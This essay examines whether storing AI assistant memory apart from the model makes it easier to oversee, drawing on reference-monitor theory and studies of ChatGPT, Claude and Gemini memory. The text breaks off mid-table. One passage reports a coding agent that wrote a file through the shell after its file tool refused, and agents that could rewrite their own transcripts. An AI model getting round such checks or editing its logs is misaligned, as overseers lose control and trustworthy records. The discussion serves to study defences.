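# Does Separating Memory and Data from the Model Make AI Assistants Easier to Oversee?

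## The claim that separate memory makes assistants easier to oversee

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Many of these assistants now remember details about their users, such as their job, diet or medical history, and bring them up in later conversations without a reminder. The companies that run the assistants usually keep this information in a database or a set of files outside the model. Some security researchers and software engineers argue that this separation lets people inspect the information, correct it and decide who may use it, none of which they can do with the inside of a model. Some of them also want to take the database away from the company altogether.

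Whether they are right depends on what "apart" means and what overseeing an assistant involves. Both are easier to define with an example.

### A wrong note about penicillin

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a rash their son developed after taking penicillin. The assistant saves the note "allergic to penicillin" about the user, who has no such allergy. Three months later, the user has a throat infection and asks which antibiotics a doctor might prescribe. The assistant steers the answer away from penicillin.

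The model's general knowledge, including what penicillin is, comes from its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any text. Mentioning a rash does not change them. Talking to a model almost never changes its weights. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) treat the belief that it does as the first misconception to correct.

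The model receives a context, which is the text that the surrounding software gives it for one response. The model keeps nothing between responses, so the context has to contain everything it needs. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes how the software stores the conversation history and sends it back to the model with every new message. In March 2026, Waites put the limit on a context at 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) for current models and perhaps a million for the most advanced, and the length of one academic paper at roughly 10,000. Years of conversation will not fit, so the software has to store most of it elsewhere and fetch the relevant parts.

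The penicillin note is kept in the memory store, a database or set of files outside the weights that holds information about a user between sessions. When the user asks about antibiotics, the software searches the store, finds the note and places it in the context alongside the question, a process called retrieval. The model then uses both to answer.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, writes the process as a pair of equations. With a few terms left out, they are:

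*a* = π(*x*, *R*(*M*, *x*))

*M*′ = *U*(*M*, *x*, *a*)

Here *x* is the user's message, *M* is the content of the memory store, *R* is retrieval, π is the model with its weights, and *a* is the answer. *U* updates the store from *M* to *M*′. The penicillin note entered the store through *U* and caused harm when *R* retrieved it. Du points out that what the assistant does shapes what it saves, which in turn shapes what it does next, so a single bad entry can spoil a long run of later answers.

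Such entries arise easily. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much from this request records that the user is no longer allergic. This error is the reverse of the penicillin mistake and is more dangerous.

### Three degrees of separation

People who say that memory is "separate" from the model can mean at least three things.

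Separate storage means only that the memory is kept outside the model's weights, as the penicillin note and any other database entry are. Separate rules means that a component other than the model, called a policy layer, controls which entries the assistant may read or write. Engineers can also build the policy layer to log each request. Separate holder means that someone other than the provider, the company that runs the assistant and its model, keeps the store. The holder could be the user or a third party the user picks.

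ChatGPT has separate storage but neither of the others. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says users can review and edit what the assistant has saved. Google's Gemini now has a similar feature, as Campbell (2026) reported in November in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. But OpenAI keeps the store, and according to the help page, "ChatGPT decides which available information is relevant to a response". Even when a user switches Memory off, OpenAI reserves limited safety and security uses of the user's context for rare, high-risk situations.

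The user also doesn't write most of what the store contains. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT memories and found that the system had extracted 95.36% of them from conversation unprompted. Users had directly requested the other 4.64%.

Memory can also be stored outside the AI company's control while the model still decides what goes into it. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build their own assistants on Claude, keeps the memory files in storage that the developer controls. Claude asks to view a file, create one or replace a line in it, and the developer's application carries out the request and returns the result. Anthropic need not hold the files, though for the user this may only mean that another company, the developer, holds them. By default, Claude chooses what to write down and what to look up, but the developer can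 add rules, including code that runs separately from the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude "usually refuses" to save sensitive information, and a developer who wants a stronger guarantee should write code that removes it before saving.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) takes separate rules much further. It describes a personal assistant that talks to someone alone and also takes part in that person's group chats, where a fact shared in private should not surface. A separate component checks who is present and admits or excludes each entry before the software assembles the context. The paper argues that filtering the finished answer would be too late, because the model would already have read the private fact, which may have influenced even an answer that looks harmless. A rule of this kind could keep the penicillin note out of a chat with colleagues even if the model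 requested it, but it would not correct the false information in the note.

### What overseeing an assistant involves

Oversight is a loose word. Here it covers four tasks, each of which someone might want to carry out on the penicillin note:

1. Seeing what the assistant holds about a person. Somebody has to be able to find the note, and any copies of it.
2. Tracing how the assistant used it. This means connecting the odd advice about antibiotics to the note, and the note to the conversation about the son's rash.
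3. Correcting or deleting it, so that the next answer no longer rests on it.
4. Limiting what is done with it. A user with a real allergy might want a pharmacist's assistant to read the note and a shopping assistant never to see it.

A user can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the next. For example, a user who finds the note on the memory page may not know which answers it influenced.

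Users are the most likely to know that an entry about them is false, but others can oversee an assistant too. The provider can look across millions of accounts and notice patterns that no single user could, such as its assistant repeatedly confusing parents with their children. If the provider grants access, an outside auditor, such as a security firm or a university group, can check whether the provider describes its system accurately. A regulator can compel the provider to act. Loomba and Leong list the main legal grounds: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, and California's privacy law also gives a right to correction. The Californian law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so it can cover an allergy that the assistant inferred as well as one that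 the user stated. Loomba and Leong add that separate storage makes these duties easier to apply, because saved entries typically sit in "identifiable, queryable storage" that resembles the databases privacy law already covers, while the contents of a trained model are opaque.

### The claim in its proponents' words

*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) makes the case most directly. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, says that personal assistants fail by working from wrong or outdated information about people, and that there is no standard way to fix it. He proposes separating people's personal data stores from the AI systems that use them. He argues that users who own and control the store are harder to manipulate, because "you see what data it's using and can correct it". The assistant also can't easily convince users that they are wrong about themselves, since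 they hold the authoritative record.

Schneier's second reason is that designing AI systems and keeping data secure and accurate require different kinds of expertise. If the two are separated, progress on security doesn't have to depend on progress on AI.

The essay sets six requirements for such a store. It should take in personal data of every kind, serve many different models, be able to prove that its data are accurate, resist attackers who want to read or alter it, and be easy to use. The sixth requirement, fine-grained control and audit, is the closest to the four tasks above. Users would decide who may see which portions and under what circumstances, withdraw that permission quickly, and check who had accessed the store. Schneier is therefore asking for all three degrees of separation at once, and the memory page in ChatGPT or Gemini, though it may be useful, does not test the proposal.

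Schneier would let the store hold conclusions that other systems have drawn about the user and "maybe even raw weights in a personal LLM" (a language model adapted to one person). Storing weights fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, because the user would be unable to read them even though they would be separate from the provider.

Schneier is also Chief of Security Architecture at Inrupt, a stake that the essay discloses. Inrupt sells software based on Solid, the open specification for user-controlled data stores that Tim Berners-Lee began. A month after the essay appeared on Schneier's blog, Inrupt used it in *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (2026) to pitch its products to banks, retailers and other large firms. Inrupt promises these firms that their liability will fall "massively" once customers control their own data. Users might have mixed feelings about that,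 since they may take on the blame for errors in their data along with control of it. None of this refutes the argument, but the essay reports no test of it, so the argument rests on reasoning alone.

Others have reached similar designs from different starting points. *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, by Shah, South and colleagues, proposes a user-owned layer that stores preferences in ordinary language, replacing the guesses each company now makes from behaviour. The layer would give people "granular, revocable control over how their data steers AI systems", and they could take it from one assistant to another. In the design document for *Eywa* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, the delivery of memories is separate from the model that writes the answer, so different models can use the same memories. Every memory that can feed an answer should be traceable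 to the evidence behind it, and every piece of evidence should remain removable. The penicillin note, for example, would link to the conversation about the son, where the mistake is obvious.

The most radical version, which has circulated in online forums, treats the model as a stateless engine and keeps all lasting memory in a layer the user controls. That layer filters each request by the user's own rules and sends only what the task needs. The provider's model computes an answer and retains nothing, so the provider has no stored record to leak, sell or hand over. But the model can't use information without receiving it. If a user with an allergy asks about antibiotics, the note about the allergy has to enter the context, which sends it to whoever runs the model. This design therefore reduces what the provider accumulates, but the provider can still see what the assistant is using.

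### The doubt

All these proposals make *M* in Du's equations readable, and some also make *R* readable, but none changes π. No one can read a model's weights like a note, and a person who knows exactly which note went into the context still may not know what the model will do with it.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) shows how wide that gap can be. Cahyono gave five models 100 everyday questions whose answers needed to include certain critical points. For instance, one user asks where to set up a generator out of the rain, and the stored facts mention an attached garage, so the answer must warn about carbon monoxide. With only the relevant facts in memory, between 4% and 16% of answers missed a critical point, depending on the model. Cahyono then added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory. The share of answers missing a critical point rose for every model, from 4%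 to 12% for GPT-6 Luna at one end and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at the other. Of those answers, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything had been left out.

The two AI judges that did the grading agreed on only 82% of the individual points, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The direction was the same in all five models.

A user looking for the cause would open the memory page and find an accurate entry that does not mention leaving out warnings. A brief answer did not have to omit the warning. The same Gemini model once kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer to the generator question. The penicillin note is an easier case because a reader can see that it is false.

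Asking an assistant about its memory is a poor substitute for inspecting its records. OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. Waites similarly asked an assistant whether its software had replaced its conversation history with a summary. The logs showed that this had just happened, but the assistant said it had not. It described the summary in its context accurately but insisted that the system had supplied it as a briefing at the start. After Waites added a line to the context giving the number of replacements so far, the assistant answered correctly. The model had been reasoning from the text in its context, which until then had not recorded where the summary came from.

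Both cases also offer the proponents some support. Waites could tell that the assistant was wrong because a log existed outside the model. Cahyono could measure the effect of one line of memory by adding it, changing nothing else and asking again, which would have been far harder if the preference had been stored in the weights. A memory store that doesn't explain an assistant's behaviour may still let people experiment on that behaviour. Separate storage alone doesn't ensure that users, auditors or regulators can run such experiments in practice.

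## Why separation should help, and the conditions it depends on

Engineers controlled programs by limiting their access to data long before AI assistants existed. In the early 1970s, many people shared each large computer, so a program had to be able to use some of the stored data but not the rest. Most of the reasoning behind today's proposals for AI memory comes from three texts of that period. These texts are about ordinary programs, whose instructions an engineer can read, so not all of their reasoning applies to language models.

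### Information hiding

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas considered how to make programs easier to change. He preferred to give each design decision, such as the format for storing data, to a single module, which the others reach only through a few fixed operations. This approach, called information hiding, lets a programmer replace the inside of one module without touching the rest. His example was a small program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. The obvious way to divide it is by step, with one module to read the lines, one to rearrange the words, one to sort and one to print, but then every module relies on how the lines are stored, and a programmer who changes the storage format has to change them all.

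The Human Context Protocol, the user-owned preference layer described earlier, applies the idea to assistants. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's design places a server between the assistant and the software that manages the memory, and it works however either is designed. The server offers three operations: describing what kinds of preference exist, searching preferences and updating them. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype, and the lab aims to build a reference implementation. The hope in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that data security can advance independently of AI depends on the same kind of boundary.

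A fixed set of operations also limits what an overseer sees. If a user switches assistants and a search returns only the penicillin note, the new assistant receives the error without the conversation that explains it. Information hiding also relies on programmers to respect the boundary, since it does not stop a program from reading the stored data directly.

### A guard that every request must pass

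The US Air Force needed an actual barrier because it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and one of them might be a hostile agent with a valid account who could write programs to attack the system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write".

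Anderson required three things of the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can give itself any permission. The system must invoke it every time, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

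A commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, met none of these conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it read or wrote data for the program. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Teams had broken into the system as an exercise, though Anderson put little weight on such tests, because a team's failure to break in would not show whether a system was secure.

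*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives broader advice. Its principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance, so the system needs a dependable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier permission, because the owner may since have withdrawn it.

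Under the principle of least privilege, each program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. If only a pharmacist's assistant can read the note about a user's penicillin allergy, and the user sees the allergy mentioned on a shopping site, they can start by checking that assistant.

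Anderson's reference monitor can be relied on only if the computer has identified every user correctly, the building and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that access controls can create false confidence, because a designer has to anticipate every threat and can hardly prove that they have. Even a flawless reference monitor, like any access rule, would not correct the penicillin note.

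*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, puts the AI assistant in the position of Anderson's hostile user. It argues that the memory system should control what it releases and treat every assistant as untrusted. An assistant will use whatever information helps it finish its task, and it can be manipulated through text it reads. A user may also connect several assistants to one store, and the information is then only as safe as the least secure assistant allows.

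Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply Anderson's requirements to coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A written instruction to the model, such as "stay in this folder", meets none of them. The model may ignore it, hostile text in the same context can override it, and nobody can establish in advance how the model will respond. A check in code outside the model does better, but only on the route it covers. The file tool in Google's Gemini CLI refused to write outside the permitted folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file there through the shell, which runs typed commands. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused.

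Anderson had allowed that even a Honeywell machine of that era could host a secure lookup system, provided that the software checked every reference to the data, trustworthy people had built it, and users could only submit queries. An assistant that can only search, add, update and delete entries in somebody else's memory store is in roughly the same position as those users, unlike an assistant with a command line on the computer that holds the memory files.

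### The argument in symbols

Du's equations had no place for a policy layer, so the argument for separation needs a slightly different pair. Let *M* be the memory store and *q* the request, including the conversation so far. The policy layer *P* selects the entries that the model may see for this request, and the result is the view, *v*. The model, with weights *w*, computes the answer *y*:

*v* = *P*(*M*, *q*)

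*y* = *f*(*w*, *v*, *q*)

An overseer with the right access can read *M*, the rules in *P* and a saved copy of *v*. Nobody can read *f* in any useful way, but the argument doesn't require it. Take two stores that are identical except that *M*₁ contains the penicillin note and *M*₂ does not. If the policy layer keeps the note out of the view, then *P*(*M*₁, *q*) = *P*(*M*₂, *q*), and therefore

*f*(*w*, *P*(*M*₁, *q*), *q*) = *f*(*w*, *P*(*M*₂, *q*), *q*)

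The answer is the same with or without the note. More precisely, the probabilities of the possible answers are the same, since assistants usually choose their words partly at random. The only fact about the model that the argument uses is that it has no inputs besides *w*, *v* and *q*.

So a record missing from the view had no influence on the answer, but a record in the view may have had some. To find out, the overseer can run Cahyono's kind of test, asking the same question with and without the record enough times to distinguish its effect from chance. Deleting the record from the store can distort the result, because many systems retrieve a fixed number of entries, up to ten in the tests by Goel and colleagues. The next most relevant entry then takes the deleted record's place and may itself change the answer. Removing the record from the saved view instead avoids this problem.

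*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) writes the requirement on the view as a product. For each retrieved fragment *d*, Read(*d*) is 1 if the rules on such things as classification, access, scope and purpose all permit its use, and 0 otherwise. The system may build the context only if

∏ Read(*d*) = 1

where the product runs over every fragment in the context. One forbidden fragment makes it 0 and disqualifies the whole context. The paper puts whatever the assistant proposes to save through a check of its own. Ordinary retrieval has no such test and simply picks the entries that most resemble the question. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore insists that resemblance alone does not make an entry eligible, and that the policy on it must also allow its use.

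### Seven conditions

The equality holds on paper because *f* has exactly three inputs. In a working product somebody has to make that true, and then do something with it. This takes seven conditions:

1. The store holds all the saved information about the user. A copy of the penicillin note in an old transcript defeats the argument if the assistant can still read the transcript.
2. Every read and every write passes through the policy layer, which logs it. Otherwise the saved view may be incomplete.
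3. Deletion reaches derived records. A summary that tells the assistant to avoid penicillin has to go along with the note.
4. The weights have not absorbed the records. If the provider trained the model on the conversation about the rash, *w* itself may depend on it.
5. Only authorised parties can write to the store.
6. Information that enters the view does not leave by a forbidden route, such as a message to the wrong person.
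7. Someone uses the controls.

Complete storage, full deletion and clean weights prevent a record from influencing an answer in hidden ways, and logging lets an overseer check this. The equality does not depend on the other conditions in the list, so it would hold even for a store full of planted entries that no one ever looked at.

Existing systems fall short on several of these conditions. When Li and colleagues deleted a memory file in the coding agents they tested, the text remained in the session transcript. Two of the three agents could also rewrite their own transcripts once the permission checks were off. A transcript that the assistant can rewrite cannot serve as the log, which has to be stored somewhere the assistant can't write.

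*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system built on the motto "rent the LLM, own the memory", shows how hard it is to cover every route. Each operation on its main route for saving a memory has an authenticated author, a policy decision and a lasting receipt. Some other tools get the policy decision without the shared receipt, and older ways of changing the memory do not yet have the full scheme. The paper presents that scheme "not as a property already enforced on every surface". By Anderson's reasoning, each exempt route is part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny.

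*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that compares the public documentation of deployed assistants, finds that consumer products usually only let users edit memory or switch it off. They rarely show which memories the system derived from which others. Without that history, nobody outside the company can tell whether a deletion was complete. The design in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* records this history for every entry, along with the entry's writer and source.

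Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified the last three conditions. They treated unauthorised changes as a separate danger from unauthorised reading, since an intruder can alter a record without seeing it. David Clark and David Wilson later worked out rules for who may change data and how. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted to control information after its release. Their example was a tax adviser who needs to know a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Computer systems that could enforce such a restriction were rare and incomplete in 1975, and Butler Lampson had described a related difficulty, the confinement problem, in 1973. To make the controls usable, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted them to match the user's own idea of what needs protecting, because people make mistakes when they have to translate their wishes into an unfamiliar system of permissions.

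### One request through the Stanford design

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) came out of a March workshop that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services. It proposes five components for a memory layer that the user governs. One of its examples is Ethan, a child whose family moves to a new state. A parent allows the new clinic to see Ethan's vaccination data and nothing else in the health record. The report describes the components in general terms, but in Ethan's case a request would go roughly like this:

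1. The clinic's software sends a search to the tool interface, with a token (a digital pass) that stands for the parent's permission. The interface accepts a few constrained operations: add, search, update and delete.
2. The authorization service checks that the token is valid and that it covers vaccination data. If the parent has revoked it, the request ends here.
3. The context router works out which entries the clinic needs and strips out unrelated fields.
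4. The memory store supplies the entries. They are in readable language, and each has a date, a source, a category and a level of confidence.
5. The audit log records which software read which entries and when. The system can add lines to it but not change old ones.

In the symbols above, the store is *M*, the authorization service and the router together make up *P*, and the clinic receives *v*.

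Stanford HAI calls two rules non-negotiable. No outside application ever gets unrestricted access, and trust must rest on operations that the system enforces and others can audit, not on the applications' good behaviour. Revoking the clinic's token blocks its next request, but the clinic keeps the data it has already received. Stanford HAI's report leaves open how a withdrawal of consent should reach institutions that already have the data.

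Ethan's sample record also contains an impossible date. It lists his last flu vaccination as 12 October 2026, but the record was last updated on 2 February 2026 and is marked "confirmed". Even if all five components worked perfectly, the clinic would still receive this date and might skip a flu shot because of it. Someone could at least see from the recorded source whom to ask. A simple automatic check on dates would have caught the error.

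### When the router is a language model

Engineers know how to build and test most of these components as ordinary software, but the router is harder. It needs some grasp of language to recognise, for example, that a question about antibiotics calls for the note about an allergy. Stanford HAI reports that most deployed memory systems rely on models from outside services for filtering and retrieval, which means private information goes to another company before any check on whether it should be released. Using a language model for routing also puts one inside *P*, the part an overseer is supposed to be able to read.

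This makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. A few hundred thousand instructions were already too many to verify, and a language model has far more weights than that. Verifying larger programs may still be possible in principle. Li and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers proved correct. But such a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour, and "share only what the task needs" is not exact.

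A model that acts as a guard also has to read text from the party it is guarding against. OpenAI's Codex CLI can use a second model to approve or refuse an action the agent proposes. Li and colleagues found that this reviewer receives the agent's justification for the action, and that its verdict goes into a file the agent can write to. When they made the reviewer's replies fail, the software blocked the action, which is the safe outcome. They did not try to persuade the reviewer to approve a harmful action.

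Goel and colleagues measured how well a model enforces a policy on memory. In one test of 729 tasks, an agent wrote messages to other people using a memory store that included details the recipient should not learn. With their prototype memory system and no policy, the agent revealed at least one such detail in 57.61% of tasks. They then had a model check each retrieved memory and withhold sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them. This reduced the share of tasks with leaks to 31.82%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.90% to 70.10%. Some of the remaining leaks may have occurred because the checking model could only release or withhold a whole memory, even one that mixed private details with harmless ones.

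Their other test avoids that complication. Each entry was one sentence containing one fact, and the user had banned one category, such as health information. A model screened the entries before storage. Up to 15 of the 96 banned facts still got through and came back on request, and the system lost 164 of the 1,056 facts it was allowed to keep. Without screening, nothing had kept the banned facts out. This may be good enough for a user with mild preferences, but a screen that lets through up to about one in six banned facts does not meet Anderson's definition of a reference monitor.

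The order of the components can limit the damage. Stanford HAI says that the router takes the permitted scopes into account, but not whether it first sees the whole store. Suppose that ordinary code, *G*, begins by discarding every entry the token doesn't cover, and that a model-based router, *R*, chooses from what is left:

*v* = *R*(*G*(*M*, *q*), *q*)

If *R* can only select entries, the view cannot contain anything that *G* discarded, even if *R* selects badly. The router might send the clinic more of Ethan's vaccination history than it needs, but it could not send a psychiatrist's notes. An auditor can verify *G*, which may be a short program, and treat *R* as unreliable. If the router instead receives everything, along with a description of what it may share, the permissions are again an instruction that a model might ignore. *Authorization Before Context* puts its check first for much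 the same reason, and the workshop report suggests combining small models with fixed rules and filters.

*G* still needs labels. Code can block every entry in the category "health", but something else must first put "takes lisinopril every morning" in that category. In practice, a language model would probably assign the categories when it saves the entries, and if it mislabels a health entry, the filter will let that entry through every time. But the label is part of the record, so a user or an auditor can find and correct it before any assistant requests the entry.

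## How assistants store memory and how much of it users can see

A user has to find a mislabelled entry or a falsely recorded allergy before correcting it. So the first of the seven conditions, that the store holds all the saved information about the user, is not enough. The company also has to show the user what the store holds.

### From a conversation to a stored entry

An assistant's software turns conversations into memory in up to three steps. It extracts statements that seem worth keeping, summarises them together with existing memories, and indexes the result for later retrieval. Du's update function, *U*, covers all three steps.

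Saved memories, the older of ChatGPT's two memory systems, relies mainly on extraction. During a chat, the model can add, change or delete entries by calling a tool named "bio". The model writes each entry, so if it misreads the conversation about the son's rash, it stores a false sentence.

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the newer system, describes a background process that learns from many conversations and combines them into one summary of the user. The process keeps this summary current, whereas saved memories tended to go out of date. When a trip is over, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But one sentence in the summary may draw on several chats, which makes it harder to check than an entry that the model wrote in response to one message.

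Condensing a conversation can also change its meaning. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the study of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. When ChatGPT saved such information, it tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. A week of questions about headaches might become "suffers from migraines", and the entry would look as reliable as one based on a doctor's letter.

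The index is built from stored text, and users don't normally see it. In a common design, the software converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It then converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the closest lists. Hiding the index does little harm if it only points to entries on the memory page, but if it also covers old chats, the assistant can find facts that were never saved as entries.

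### What ChatGPT saved about real people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied data from 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, to see what the bio tool had saved about them. The users had requested the data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. The files recorded each use of the tool, so the researchers could match every entry to the message just before it. They found 2,050 entries across 65 of the 80 users.

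Of the entries, 84 (4%) followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without one. Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28% of the entries. About 7% contained data from the categories that the law protects most strictly, usually health, and 35% of the participants had health information among their entries. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure over career decisions, was described in 52% of the entries.

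Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written. About 330 were not, an average of about five for each person with any memories.

Some of these percentages are rough. GPT-4o sorted the entries into the legal categories, and on a sample of 100 its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 96% figure depends on a list of trigger words, which would miss a request such as "keep this in mind". But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found nearly the same figure with different users and a list that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings, so the finding that users ask for few of their memories to be saved looks reliable.

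Both studies were possible because ChatGPT wrote its memories one at a time during conversations, and the users' data files recorded this. A background process that rewrites the whole memory may not leave such a record. If it doesn't, researchers could not repeat these studies on the newer system.

### From a stored entry to an answer

The software selects which stored information to add to the model's context. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant information only when doing so is likely to improve the answer. Google similarly says that Gemini determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or data from connected apps could help. So in both products, the user can't tell from the memory page which parts of it will reach the model.

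Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two ways Claude can retrieve past information. Claude can read its memory, which is a set of topics it has saved. For paying users, it can also search old chats, and the user can see each search in the conversation. An older version of Claude's memory, still available to some large organisations, summarises the user's chats every 24 hours and supplies the whole summary to each new conversation outside a project. This is wasteful when most of the summary is irrelevant, but a user who has read the summary knows what Claude received from it.

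### What the companies display

Users of ChatGPT's newer system see a memory summary, a page of text about themselves that they can correct. OpenAI says the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers and may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable.

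Some users can switch back to saved memories, which appear as a list of separate items. The list is easier to check than a summary, but it leaves out ChatGPT's other sources, which can include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The newer page also has a button labelled "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the information. A user who pressed it for the penicillin note might stop noticing the error even though it was still stored.

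Anthropic says the opposite about Claude: "Everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete. For most users, this list replaces a summary, the reverse of OpenAI's change. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion, so the penicillin note should not exist unless the user has switched on the setting that allows it. Claude should never save some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even on request.

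Anthropic's claim covers only what Claude has saved as memory. To find everything Claude could use about the supposed allergy, a paying user has to look through both the topics and the old chats. Deleting the chat about the rash does not delete a topic that Claude created from it. In business accounts, Anthropic logs when an administrator turns memory on or off but not when a member edits an individual memory, so the log would not show that someone had changed the note.

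Gemini's memory page appeared in November. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that it was officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) said users could check "exactly what Gemini knows about you", whereas *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) called the page a "snapshot view" of what Gemini remembers from conversations.

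The second description seems safer because Gemini, with the user's permission, draws on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and search history as well as conversations. In instructions that predate the new page, Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in the remaining chats or app. A change inside a connected app, such as deleting an email, may take days to affect Gemini.

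The French company Mistral AI calls its assistant Vibe (formerly Le Chat). Mistral AI's *Memories* says that the Memories tab shows everything Vibe has saved, newest first, and that users can edit or delete each item. The company also says that Vibe saves only what users state explicitly and infers nothing further. A system that followed this rule would not have turned the son's rash into the parent's allergy, but it could still save health information that the user stated. Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* says that the company cannot always reliably tell sensitive data from other data, so anyone who wants the feature must consent to the processing of both.

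Mistral AI is replacing Memories with a feature called Knowledge, which stores "a broader range of information". The promise of a complete list may not hold after the change.

### Files that a user can open

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, reads instructions from a plain text file named CLAUDE.md. *How Claude Remembers You Now*, a post by MemoryPlugin, a company that sells memory software, explains that users write the file themselves and that Claude Code loads it at the start of every session. Users don't need a memory page to see what the file contains, because they can open it in any text editor, search it and compare it with last month's version. Storing and retrieving memory are both simple here, since the user does the writing and the software inserts the file without choosing among entries.

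The drawback is that users have to maintain the file themselves. Few people would write down their diet, job and medical history for an assistant and keep the file current, and companies automated memory to spare them this work. A long file also takes up room in every context. Even when users can read the file, information may also be stored elsewhere. In the tests of coding agents described earlier, text from a deleted memory file remained in the session transcript. The user of a coding agent can at least search the computer for such copies. Anthropic says Claude's topics are also files, but users see them through a settings page and have to trust that the page is complete.

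### Comparing the memory page with the assistant's answers

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) checked whether assistants' memory pages are complete. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, including a blood type, a home address, a favourite food, a bankruptcy and a history of drug use. They then opened free accounts for them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot. In scripted chats, each persona mentioned the attributes in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. The scripts included typing errors and unfinished sentences, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

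A test like this has to distinguish memory from guessing, because an assistant that names pizza as someone's favourite food may only be guessing. The researchers therefore chose values that were plausible but rare, such as an unusual chronic illness in a young adult. For identity numbers, they generated 100 random values in the right format and picked from those that were hardest for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict. If an assistant produces such a value in a new conversation, it almost certainly has a record of it.

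The method works less well for attributes with only a few possible values, such as gender or marital status, because assistants can guess them. Jarin and colleagues report no comparison with accounts that had never mentioned these attributes, which would have shown how often the assistants guess correctly.

These companies' APIs don't give access to memory, so the researchers wrote a program to use the websites as a person would. It ran for about 400 hours in June and July 2026 and completed about 3,800 sessions. GPT-4.1 then checked whether each answer contained the true value. It was right on 99% of a sample of 500 answers that people had also labelled.

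To measure what users can see, the researchers deleted the chat histories but left the saved memory in place. They looked for each attribute in three ways: reading the memory page if there was one, asking a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking about the attribute by name. The table converts their percentages into numbers of attributes.

| Assistant | On the memory page | From a general question | From specific questions | Found by any of the three |
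|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
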